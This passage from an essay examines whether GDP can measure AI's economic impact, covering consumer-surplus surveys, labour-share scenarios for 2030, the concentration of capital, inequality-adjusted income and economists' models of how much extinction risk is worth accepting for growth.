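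One objection is that GDP already reflects spending on advertising, which pays for many free services. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that advertisers pay for people's attention, regardless of how much those people benefit. A page that changes a few readers' lives can earn less than one that thousands glance at. Others object that GDP was meant only to measure production. According to the manuscript, this is exactly why another measure is necessary. That seems right, though it also means that a high GDP-B does not show that official GDP is wrong.

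For AI, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for one month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers fitted a curve to the share who refused at each amount, and used it to estimate the average compensation that users would need. In March 2026 this was $124.50 a month, so

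annual consumer surplus = $124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 ≈ $172 billion

The latest estimate, from Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion by the same method in July 2025. The rise since March came from having more users, as the average value per user fell slightly. For comparison, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the main AI companies' worldwide consumer revenue in 2025 at $14.2 billion, using a forecast by the research firm Gartner.

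The total depends heavily on a minority of users. Half of all users in March 2026 would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while 12 percent refused even $500. Counting each of those refusals as $500 accounts for $60 of the $124.50 average, so almost half the total comes from people whose real valuation is unknown. The researchers reasonably describe their $500 cap as conservative, since some of these people would demand more. But the offers were hypothetical, and some people may have refused amounts they would accept if the money were real.

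The respondents may also have been unusually keen on AI. About a quarter of them had a paid subscription. If 2.9 percent of consumers pay for AI, as Egan and colleagues found, and 56 percent of adults use it, only about one user in twenty pays. Employer-provided subscriptions could explain part of the difference. Still, frequent users valued AI much more than infrequent ones, so a sample with too many frequent users would make the total too high.

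Even taken at face value, the surplus is small relative to the whole economy. The increase of $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026 is about 0.2 percent of American GDP. Adding it to the official figures would raise growth slightly, leaving it far below the 10 percent that Nadella proposed as a test. However, the gap between what GDP records and what users gain may last. Egan and colleagues found that consumers switch easily between AI services, and expect competition to hold down prices and leave much of the benefit with users.

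### The reply from earlier technologies

Economists had a similar argument about computers and the internet. Productivity growth had slowed in rich countries just as digital technology was spreading, and some suspected that the statistics were missing its benefits. According to Korinek and McKelvey's summary, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) and Syverson (2017) both found that the mismeasurement was real but too small to explain the slowdown, and that it did not match the pattern of slowdowns across countries.

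Statistics have always missed some of the value of new products, including radio and television. If they miss the same amount of growth every year, measured growth is too low but its trend is correct. For AI too, mismeasurement can explain why measured growth has not accelerated only if the error is getting larger.

A measurement error can also be large for one industry but small for the whole economy. In 2018, Byrne and two other economists found that official price indices had substantially understated how fast semiconductor prices were falling. But chips were a small part of the economy, partly because they were getting so cheap, so the error had little effect on the overall figures. Korinek and McKelvey accept this history and do not claim that mismeasurement of AI is now large enough to change the headline figures materially.

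Another weakness of their price index is that it measures quality by benchmark performance. Conversable Economist argues that extra speed and power may be very valuable up to a point and worth much less beyond it. Korinek and McKelvey concede this, adding that people often use a powerful model for a simple task that a weaker one could do. Their real AI GDP for 2025 is $31 trillion in 2023 dollars, which is about the size of the entire American economy and far more than people would have paid in 2023 for the AI services of 2025.

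The consumer surveys give a rough check. The average value that Americans placed on a month of AI rose by 27 percent from July 2025 to March 2026, then slipped. If the trend in Korinek and McKelvey's index had continued, a dollar would have bought more than six times as much AI at the end of those eight months as at the start. The two numbers measure different things, and the surveys do not cover what AI is worth to firms. But a gap this wide is good evidence that AI's benchmark performance has improved much more than its value, at least for ordinary users.

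### If AI replaces labour

Korinek and McKelvey answer that AI could eventually differ from earlier technologies in a way that matters for measurement. Better chips made workers more productive, and free websites entertained people who had time to look at them. In both cases a person had to use the technology to produce the benefit, so the number of people and the hours in their day limited how large the benefit could get and how much of it statisticians could miss.

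If AI instead learned to do most mental work itself, and later most physical work using robots, human time would no longer be the bottleneck. People would then compare the price of AI with a worker's wages, rather than with the price of last year's model as they do today. Its price might fall more slowly or even rise, and the rapid growth in AI capacity could begin to produce growth in the whole economy.

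This is a good reason not to assume that future errors will be as small as past ones, but a weaker reason to expect GDP to miss an AI boom. Korinek and McKelvey themselves say that the headline figures might begin to show the growth at that stage, perhaps abruptly, if statisticians measured it correctly. A firm that replaced its staff with AI and sold twice as much at the same price would raise real GDP under the existing rules.

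The existing rules would fail for services that statisticians value at cost, such as those of a welfare office. Replacing expensive workers with cheap software lowers the measured output of these services even if they improve. Valuing services at cost does limited harm while people do most of the work, because wages give at least some idea of how much work gets done. If AI did most of it, the cost of a service would be a very poor measure of how much service people received.

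## The view that an average hides who gains and who loses

Even if statisticians measured output perfectly, GDP per person would still be an average. Suppose ten people each earn $50,000 a year. One of them buys an AI system that raises her income to $550,000. Average income doubles to $100,000, although the other nine still earn $50,000. The median, the income of the person in the middle, also stays at $50,000.

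Most people get their share of output through wages, so economists who worry about who gains and who loses usually ask what AI will do to the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers. *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026) reports that the Nobel laureate Michael Spence thinks AI may barely show up in the statistics and still widen wealth inequality.

### Three scenarios for 2030

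In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) worked out what different assumptions about AI would mean for the American economy by the start of 2030. The paper was published by the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic. Its scenarios are not forecasts and have no probabilities attached.

In the model, output comes from many tasks, such as reviewing a contract, and firms give each one to a worker or to capital, whichever is cheaper. AI can help a worker do a task or do it alone. When AI does it alone, the money that paid the worker goes to the owners of capital instead. AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of workers. People who lose these jobs look for work elsewhere, but a software engineer needs time to become an electrician, so unemployment rises.

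In the modest scenario, AI performs 4 percent of the economy's work in 2030, half of it without a worker, and creates one new task for people for every two it takes over. In the substantial scenario, AI performs 12 percent of the work, three quarters of it alone. In the extreme scenario, it performs 30 percent, nine tenths of it alone. It also more than doubles productivity on that work and creates no new tasks for people.

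| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, % above no-AI path | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| GDP growth, % a year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Labour share, % of income | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Average wage, % above no-AI path | 0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| Cognitive wage, % above no-AI path | 0 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Other wages, % above no-AI path | 0 | 1.1 | 5.9 | 33.6 |
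| Unemployment, % | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

In an accompanying survey, 10,980 American adults predicted what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. With their typical answers as inputs, the model produced results close to the substantial scenario. In that scenario, the labour share falls by four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

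The extreme scenario easily passes Nadella's 10 percent test, yet workers as a group gain almost nothing from AI. If GDP without AI is 1, then

labour income without AI = 0.60 × 1.00 = 0.60

labour income with AI = 0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.594

Practically all the extra output goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher than it would have been.

This calculation assumes that labour would have kept its 60 percent share without AI. It also compares 2030 with AI to 2030 without AI. The model's economy grows by 2 percent a year even without AI, so total labour income in the extreme scenario is still about 13 percent higher in 2030 than in 2024, the same increase as there would be without AI.

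The result may seem to conflict with the 9.7 percent rise in the average wage, but that average covers only people with jobs. Unemployment of 11.9 percent instead of 3.8 means that 88.1 percent of the labour force is working instead of 96.2, so

labour income relative to the no-AI path = 1.097 × 88.1 ÷ 96.2 ≈ 1.005

That is a gain of half a percent, which matches the paper's figure. The two methods differ by 1 to 2 percent, partly because 0.45 and 1.32 are rounded.

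The labour total is misleading too, because total pay in cognitive occupations falls by 31 percent while pay in all other occupations rises by nearly the same amount. How cognitive workers bear the loss depends on how fast wages adjust. If wages adjusted immediately, cognitive pay would be 42 percent below its no-AI path, with no extra unemployment among cognitive workers. If wages adjusted very slowly, cognitive pay would be 3 percent above that path, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

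Korinek and colleagues state that they leave out catastrophic risks, politics, business cycles and financial crises. In their model, lost wages cannot reduce demand and cause further job losses. All workers in a group earn the same wage, and a displaced worker who finds a job in the other group immediately earns that group's full wage. The model also rules out rapid progress in robotics, so the 34 percent gain for electricians and other non-cognitive workers looks fragile. It does not specify who owns the capital, so it cannot show how many people share the 81 percent gain. An office worker with a large pension fund might gain overall.

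### How elastic capital helps workers

The result that workers gain nothing depends heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. To a first approximation,

0.6 × change in wages + 0.4 × change in the cost of capital ≈ gain in total factor productivity

where the weights are the shares of income that go to labour and capital. In the substantial scenario the productivity gain is about 3 percent. If the cost of capital stayed the same, wages would rise by about 5 percent. But firms want more computers to run AI, which pushes up the cost of renting capital by 4.6 percent. That uses up 1.8 points of the gain and leaves workers with a rise of about 2 percent.

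If firms could get any amount of capital at an unchanged price, the whole gain from new technology would go to wages. Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot arithmetic*, showed that under plausible assumptions new technology raises the average wage as long as investment goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods, a condition the data support. A working-paper version added the condition that technology must not reduce competition. Caselli and Manning accepted that some groups of workers may lose, unless people can choose their occupation freely or the winners compensate those who lose.

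Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in the cost of renting capital increases its supply by 3 percent. When they reran the extreme scenario with a supply increase of only 1 percent, the average wage was 9 percent below its no-AI path. With unlimited capital at the old price, it was 30 percent above. Multiplying the labour share by GDP puts total labour income about 17 percent below the no-AI path in the first case and about 17 percent above it in the second. The near-zero effect therefore depends on the 3 percent assumption. Even with unlimited capital, the 43 percent rise in GDP greatly overstates what workers gain.

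The assumption of 3 percent is half the long-run value in Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), who argue that automation benefits owners of capital as well as highly skilled workers. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that 3 percent is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose it because investors around the world finance computing equipment, which builders can install in a year or two. This may be optimistic for 2030, since the AI boom has already made memory chips more expensive. The case for assuming elastic capital is much stronger over several decades.

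### When AI can do all essential work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers a more distant future in which computing power can do any work people do, including physical work through machines. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for growth to continue (such as producing energy), from supplementary work, which need not (perhaps live performance or academic economics). As computing power grows, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, possibly alongside people. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because automating it is not worth the cost.

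An hour of human work is then worth at most the computing power needed to replace it. In the simplest case,

output = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power that would be needed to do everyone's work, and A is output per unit of computing power. Workers receive H ÷ (Q + H) of all income. If Q starts out equal to H, they get half. If Q then grows 99-fold, they get 1 percent, while GDP per person has grown 50-fold and wages have not changed at all.

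Restrepo also argues that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. Suppose some workers left to form a zone without AI, where they would produce as much as they did before AGI. If that were more than they earned outside the zone, the move would raise total output, which is impossible in a competitive economy that already uses its resources efficiently. Their wages outside must therefore be at least as high as the value of what they would produce inside.

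This guarantee applies only to the total, so particular workers can still lose, and Restrepo expects sudden pay cuts if AI abruptly learns the last task that kept a skill scarce. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, whereas real workers would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo acknowledges this but thinks AI would help expand the supply of both. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, are more pessimistic. In their model, wages depend on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, and collapse if machines can do everything people can.

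The prediction that the labour share goes to zero is also sensitive to exceptions. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) supposes that some essential physical task can never be automated. (Moravec's paradox is that machines find some things hard that people find easy, such as moving around.) If output is

output = technology × (cognitive work)^(1 − β) × (physical work)^β

then workers keep a share β of income however much cognitive work AI does. With β at 0.3, for example, they would keep 30 percent, and their wages would grow along with GDP. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead argues that checking AI's work will remain a human bottleneck, and that unchecked AI labour would produce output that looks valuable but damages the economy. Both objections reject Restrepo's premise that computing power can eventually do every kind of work. The one about checking describes today's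 systems well, but checking is itself a task, and the paper needs a reason why AI could never learn it.

### Who owns the capital

If nearly all income came from capital, its ownership would largely determine who was rich. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel revisit the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate without limit. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital such as a hammer is worth little without a worker to use it. As the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose. They argue that once robots can replace the workers, this effect will no longer limit the concentration of wealth.

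Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has it all. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth were in the same index fund, the Gini for income would rise to about 0.75. But Trammell and Patel expect company shares to gain much more from AI than ordinary houses do, and 42 percent of Americans own no shares. They suggest that the Gini for income could reach 0.95, and could keep rising if the rich save more and earn higher returns. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

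An earlier paper, *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018), reached a similar conclusion. It assumed that only capitalists and skilled workers save, and found that automation was good for growth and bad for equality.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replied that a rising capital share is plausible but a share of 100 percent is a knife-edge case. Unless labour became completely worthless, reaching it would require capital to accumulate forever while still earning enough to cover depreciation and persuade people to save. Rapid progress makes this harder because it makes last year's AI obsolete. Albrecht is right that easier substitution does not by itself reduce the labour share to zero. But he allows for capital shares of 60 or 70 percent, and at shares not much higher than that, GDP per person would be a very poor guide to a typical worker's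 income. In *Dos Capital*, thezvi lists a more basic assumption among the essay's implicit premises, which is that people survive the transition and thrive.

### Whether growth pays for redistribution

A larger economy has more to share. In the extreme scenario for 2030, Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring cognitive workers' income to its no-AI level would take about 9 percent of GDP, or roughly what Social Security and Medicare cost together. Everyone else would still be more than 20 percent ahead on average.

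Compensation is not always so affordable. Another scenario combined the substantial scenario's AI capabilities with the extreme scenario's disruption and a very limited supply of capital. GDP rose by 7 percent, but compensating cognitive workers would have taken 84 percent of the gain. The share needed for compensation depends largely on whether AI does the work far better than people or only slightly more cheaply.

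Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide. They think redistribution could become politically easier, since governments would no longer need to reward hard work and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. But investors could move capital abroad more easily. If capital earned 100 percent a year, investors who put all their profits into a lower-tax country could have twice as much capital there within a year. At 5 percent this would take around a decade.

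Albrecht objects that taxing capital hurts workers, because with less capital each worker produces and earns less. This objection is strong while production still needs labour, but much weaker once production no longer does. A tax that suits the world Trammell and Patel describe could therefore do harm if governments introduced it before then. Korinek and colleagues note that compensation on this scale has no precedent, and people who lost their income might also lose the political influence to demand it.

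### Correcting GDP for inequality

In 1976 the economist Amartya Sen proposed a simple correction:

adjusted income = average income × (1 − Gini coefficient)

Adjusted income equals the average of the lower income in randomly chosen pairs of people. In the ten-earner example, the Gini rises from 0 to 0.45, so adjusted income goes from $50,000 to $55,000 while average income doubles. If the American Gini rose from 0.42 to 0.95, average income would have to grow almost twelvefold to keep adjusted income the same.

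Sen's formula is much simpler than Jones and Klenow's welfare measure and a big improvement on the average, but it needs good income data. Gini coefficients usually come from household surveys, which tend to miss capital income at the top, where most of the gains go in the extreme scenario.

*GAGI* (Kandasamy, 2026) applies the formula to AI. Its Gini-Adjusted GDP per Capita Index multiplies GDP per person by one minus the Gini coefficient, divides by consumer prices, and scales the result to equal 1 in 2010. The index lags behind GDP per person in all G7 economies, and the gap widens after 2022. Kandasamy notes that the widening coincides with faster AI deployment but does not claim that AI caused it.

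The trouble is that the GDP figures in the index are already in constant 2015 dollars. Kandasamy defends dividing by consumer prices as well, on the grounds that the GDP deflator covers what a country produces and consumer prices cover what households buy. The distinction is real, but the step is not defensible. If every price and income doubled, nobody would be better or worse off and real GDP would not change, yet the index would fall by half. The correct way to use consumer prices is

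GDP per person at current prices ÷ consumer price index

which removes inflation once. Kandasamy mentions this version as a check still to be run, and expects the choice of prices to matter less than inequality. The paper's own American figures suggest the opposite. The Gini rose from 40.0 to 41.8 percent, which lowers the index by 3 percent. Consumer prices rose by 24.6 percent between January 2019 and March 2026 alone, which lowers it by about 20 percent. The widening gap is therefore mostly ordinary inflation, and the index says very little about AI.

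Distributional national accounts take more work but are much more informative. Economists assign every dollar of national income, including profits that companies keep, to someone. Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman found that average American income before tax grew by about 60 percent from 1980 to 2014, while the average for the poorer half of adults barely changed. The results depend on how researchers assign income that does not appear on tax returns. Gerald Auten and David Splinter assigned it differently and found a much smaller rise in inequality. These accounts could show directly how much of the extra capital income from AI reached ordinary households, although tax data take a long time to arrive.

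The commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, which reported to the French government in 2009, doubted that any single number could measure well-being. Its members pointed out that a driver would not want one dial that added the car's speed to the fuel left in the tank. The commission recommended paying more attention to household income, consumption and wealth than to production, and publishing medians and other information about distribution alongside averages. It also wanted indicators of health, education, political voice, insecurity and the environment.

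In the extreme scenario, such a dashboard would show that GDP was a third higher, unemployment had tripled and office workers were earning less than they would have without AI. These figures would not be enough to tell whether the country was better off, and politicians could quote whichever one suited them. The dashboard is therefore a poor test of how much AI matters overall, but a government would need the separate figures to decide whom to compensate.

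## The view that GDP leaves out security and the risk of catastrophe

Data on incomes and jobs describe how people live now, and would stay the same if the chance of a disaster that killed everyone rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. GDP has the same gap because it measures the value of one period's output, and statisticians deduct nothing for the chance that later periods will have none. The extinction line in the Dallas Fed's chart can therefore match the others until the year of the disaster.

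Danger can even raise GDP, because protection and repair often count as output. Suppose criminals start using AI to attack public hospitals' computers, and the government hires 1,000 unemployed security engineers at $150,000 each. GDP rises by $150 million, because statisticians value this kind of government service at cost, but patients are at best as safe as they were before the attacks. If the attackers still wreck some equipment, its replacement counts as investment, and statisticians don't subtract the loss because GDP is a gross measure.

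The effect on GDP is smaller if the engineers leave other jobs, because what they used to produce is lost. Firms' spending on their own protection often adds nothing to GDP directly, since security services are intermediate goods. But a dollar of government defence counts the same in GDP as a dollar of anything else people buy. Kuznets's objection to counting all government purchases as final product also applies to this spending.

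### Adding survival to welfare

Andrew Leigh's lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) makes the case against GDP in economists' own terms. Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, observed that his profession mostly studies disasters from which economies recover. Extinction is different because nobody is left to rebuild. He wrote welfare as

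W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) × u(c) × S dt

where c is consumption at time t, u(c) is the utility people get from it, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. S equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards, and E means the average over possible futures. A war or a recession lowers c for some years, while extinction sets S to zero for good.

Growth raises c, but GDP does not measure S. Leigh therefore wants economists to ask how each powerful new technology changes the hazard rate, the chance per year that S drops to zero. A society that doubled both its GDP and its extinction risk would have made "a much less impressive bargain" than the national accounts suggest.

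Leigh also argued that companies and governments are likely to spend too little on safety. A company can sell a more capable AI system, but many of the benefits of a safer one go to rivals, to foreigners and to people not yet born, who cannot pay for them. Each government can hope that others will bear the cost. He applied the same reasoning to engineered pandemics.

Growth has often made people safer, as Leigh accepted. Rich countries can afford sewers, hospitals and telescopes for spotting asteroids. He also cited a model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner in which faster growth can lower the total risk of extinction by paying for protection. So rapid growth is not in itself a sign of danger, but GDP figures don't show whether the hazard is rising or falling.

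### How much risk faster growth is worth

Charles Jones, who built the welfare measure described earlier with Klenow, worked out how large an extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for growth. In the main example in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, AI raises growth in consumption per person from 2 percent a year to 10 percent permanently. It also carries a one-time chance δ of killing everyone at the start. If being dead counts as zero, using the AI is worthwhile when

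(1 − δ) × U(with AI) > U(without AI)

where U is lifetime utility, added up over all future years. The largest acceptable risk is therefore

cutoff = 1 − U(without AI) ÷ U(with AI)

The answer depends on how much people gain from becoming very rich. Under log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. Jones set the scale using American evidence that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, so

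utility in a year = 6 + log c

where c is consumption relative to today. He discounted the future at 2 percent a year, half of it for impatience and half for the 1 percent chance of dying from ordinary causes. With consumption growing at a rate g, the sum over all future years is

U = 6 ÷ 0.02 + g ÷ 0.02²

U without AI = 300 + 50 = 350

U with AI = 300 + 250 = 550

cutoff = 1 − 350 ÷ 550 ≈ 36%

A society with these preferences would accept a chance of more than one in three that everyone dies.

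Most economists think extra consumption loses its value faster than this. They describe how fast with a coefficient γ, which is 1 for log utility. With γ at 2, Jones's formula becomes

utility in a year = 7 − 1 ÷ c

Utility today is 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. U is 325 without AI and about 342 with it, so the cutoff falls to 4.9 percent. The table gives Jones's cutoffs for this and other cases, using a γ of 1.01 to approximate log utility.

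| Largest acceptable extinction risk, % | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35 | 57 | 93 |
| γ = 2 | 4.9 | 29 | 7.1 |
| γ = 3 | 1.9 | 26.5 | 2.6 |

In later slides, Jones gave the cutoff for a γ of 2 or 3 as "2% or less", which fits only a γ of 3. With γ at 3, even infinite consumption would not justify a 3 percent risk, because people who already live well would gain little from being richer.

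The same method applies to Leigh's bargain. Under log utility, doubling everyone's consumption raises yearly utility from 6 to 6.7, or about 12 percent. If the yearly chance of extinction doubles from 1 percent to 2 percent, the expected value of the future falls by 25 percent, so the bargain is very bad. If the chance doubles from 0.01 percent to 0.02 percent, the loss is about half a percent and the bargain is very good, even though GDP growth is the same in both cases.

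Jones's results are also sensitive to the size of the risk. In a simpler version of the model, society chooses how long to run an AI that produces 10 percent annual growth and has a 1 percent chance each year of ending the world. Under log utility, the best choice is to run it for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the best choice is not to run it at all.

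The evidence does not settle the value of γ. If γ were 2, someone with twice the average income should value a year of life more than four times as highly as someone with the average income. But Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, cited studies in which the value people place on their lives rises no faster than income. That implies a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8, and a cutoff even higher than under log utility. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, used values from 0.7 to 2, a range they chose to cover the reasonable published estimates.

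They also warned that applying this kind of utility function to extinction is "uncharted territory". The studies Lashkari cited compare people who face small risks and whose incomes differ by ordinary amounts, so they are weak evidence about a 55-fold increase in consumption. On the other hand, Jones found it unappealing that log utility would justify any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. That is a fair reason to prefer a higher γ, but it is a judgement about the conclusion, not evidence about people's preferences. The 2 percent figure therefore should not be treated as an established economic estimate of acceptable risk.

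People also differ in how much risk they will accept, so it matters who decides. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Jones noted that the entrepreneurs building AI may be more willing to take risks than the average person. He also expected people in poor countries to accept more risk than people in rich ones, since they have more to gain from extra income.

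### If AI also lets people live longer

The acceptable risk rises again if AI cures diseases. Jones supposed that successful AI would halve ordinary mortality from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The rate at which people discount the future then falls from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. Even if consumption did not change at all, a constant level of utility would be worth a third more over a lifetime, and

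cutoff = 1 − 0.015 ÷ 0.02 = 25%

The cutoff stays above 25 percent however high γ is, because longer life does not have diminishing returns as extra consumption does.

This result relies on treating extinction as nothing more than many individual deaths. A 10 percent chance that everyone dies is then exactly as bad as the certain death of a random tenth of the population, because each person faces the same 10 percent risk. Jones acknowledged that many people see extinction as worse. They might think this because survivors of an ordinary disaster can have children, finish projects and remember the dead.

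Giving more weight to the distant future can justify accepting more risk. When Jones lowered the discount rate and kept the halving of mortality, the cutoff for an AI that brings infinite consumption rose above 90 percent, even with γ at 3. Future generations have more to lose from extinction, but they also gain from living twice as long, and the second effect is larger.

I would not read much into a number like that, and neither should a government, because it rests on an artificial choice between using this AI now and never having anything like it. If a safer system could deliver the same cures twenty years later, the choice would be between cures now and cures later, and the acceptable risk would be far smaller. Jones noted that his model leaves out delay. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* allowed the economy to grow by 2 percent a year without AI, including after society switches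 the AI off. In one case, this cut the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. Houlden also found that pausing to do safety research could be worthwhile, but only under some assumptions about γ, discounting and how quickly research lowers the risk.

### What safety is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. Jones uses the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use values of around $10 million when they assess safety rules. These values apply to small changes in risk and don't imply that people would accept $10 million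 to die.

Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000

per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, it comes to 5 or 6 percent of GDP a year. This assumes that the money would remove the whole risk.

Jones compared this with Covid, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, as people stayed away from shops and workplaces, in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. AI researchers' typical estimates of the risk from AI are much higher. But Jones did not claim that 4 percent was the right response to Covid, and pointed out that the pandemic was fairly short. Also, 0.3 percent is roughly the share of people who died despite the precautions, so it does not show how much risk the lost output removed. The episode better illustrates how GDP leaves out the benefits of caution, since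 the national accounts recorded the lost output as a recession but did not count the lives saved.

Jones then built a model in which people choose how much of their income to spend on safety, knowing that each extra dollar lowers the risk by less than the one before. The main inputs were as follows.

| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
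| Share of the risk that spending could remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of that removable risk eliminated by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Jones set γ to 2, discounted the future by 1 percent a year and gave no weight to future generations. In the baseline, the best policy was to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowered the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. He also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. Spending nothing was best when the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

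### A problem with the arithmetic

The recommended spending is higher than the model's own inputs justify. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs 158 percent of one year's GDP, or about $134,000 per person. This lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. Jones's own paper estimates that people would be willing to pay only 60 percent of one year's GDP to remove all of the removable risk.

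The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones counted all ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but effectively only one year of it when calculating the cost. With consistent units, spending nothing is best in the baseline. One year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, a reduction worth $25,000. Even the first dollar, which reduces the risk more than the average dollar, buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. With this correction, spending nothing would be best in most of the simulated runs, rather than in a third of them.

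Spending on safety is justified again if we assume that it works somewhat better or that AI is somewhat more dangerous. If the risk is 5 percent instead of 1 percent, the first dollar buys about $2 worth of safety, and the best level of spending in the corrected model is about 8 percent of GDP a year. In the slides from August 2025, Jones called it straightforward to justify a much smaller sum, a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion a year. That would cost about $2,800 per person over ten years, so it would pay for itself if it cut the risk by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.97 percent. With the baseline inputs, it would cut the risk by only about 0.01 points. But those inputs are guesses, and the first $100 billion spent on a neglected problem could easily achieve three times as much as Jones assumed.

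### How far to trust the inputs

The probability of extinction is the hardest input to defend. Leigh contrasted it with the risk of a house fire, which insurers can estimate from long records. There are no such records for AI. He cited a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median answers were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. The questions covered severe and permanent loss of human control as well as extinction, so multiplying the answers by the value of a life wrongly treats them as probabilities of death alone.

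Lashkari listed ways such surveys can mislead, including overconfidence and the framing of the questions. Lashkari also quoted a former president of the main American AI society, who thought the questions took the point of view of people already worried about extinction. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions a more basic assumption, criticising Jones and others for taking for granted that a superintelligence with goals unlike ours would harm people.

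These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure, but they give little support for assuming the risk is close to zero. Lashkari also pointed out that people may reasonably dislike not knowing the odds. One way to allow for this is to choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible probability, which would justify more spending than Jones's calculation does.

The effect of spending is just as uncertain. People knew during Covid that staying at home reduced infections, but it is much less clear what a government should buy to reduce the risk from AI. Lashkari noted that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast companies develop AI. The cost of these proposals would then include lost growth as well as the money spent, so a study of safety spending cannot be fully separated from the question of whether to slow AI development.

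Philosophers disagree about the value of future generations, and better data cannot resolve the dispute. On the total view, extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive because it also prevents all the worthwhile lives that would have followed. On a strict person-affecting view, people who never exist lose nothing. The value of future lives also depends on the discount rate. Leigh pointed out that at a rate of 5 percent a year, one life today would count for more than 8 billion lives in 500 years, which hardly anyone believes.

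Jones wanted to avoid this dispute by showing that even selfish people should pay for safety. With consistent units, that conclusion holds for a risk of 5 percent but not for the baseline risk of 1 percent. Jones also tried giving weight to one future generation the same size as today's population. This triples the value of survival, which is just enough to justify the first dollar of safety spending in the corrected baseline. Future generations therefore matter more to the argument than Jones's paper suggests.

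### A fault in GDP or in economics?

GDP leaves out the danger, but economists can analyze it with existing theory, as they did to reach these results. Jones used utility functions, discounting and the value of a statistical life, all of which officials already use to decide how much to spend on safer roads. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, used another standard tool, a model of competing firms. They found that in a large enough market, firms race to build AGI even when they expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

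O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) disagree. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, they argue that developing advanced AI in a growth-oriented economy is likely to increase the risks, and that AGI requires new economic theories. They would replace maximising with "satisficing", or aiming for enough, and cap resource use. They may be right that governments and firms pursue growth too single-mindedly, but standard economics does not require anyone to maximise GDP. In Jones's model with γ at 3, even infinite consumption does not justify a 3 percent chance of extinction.

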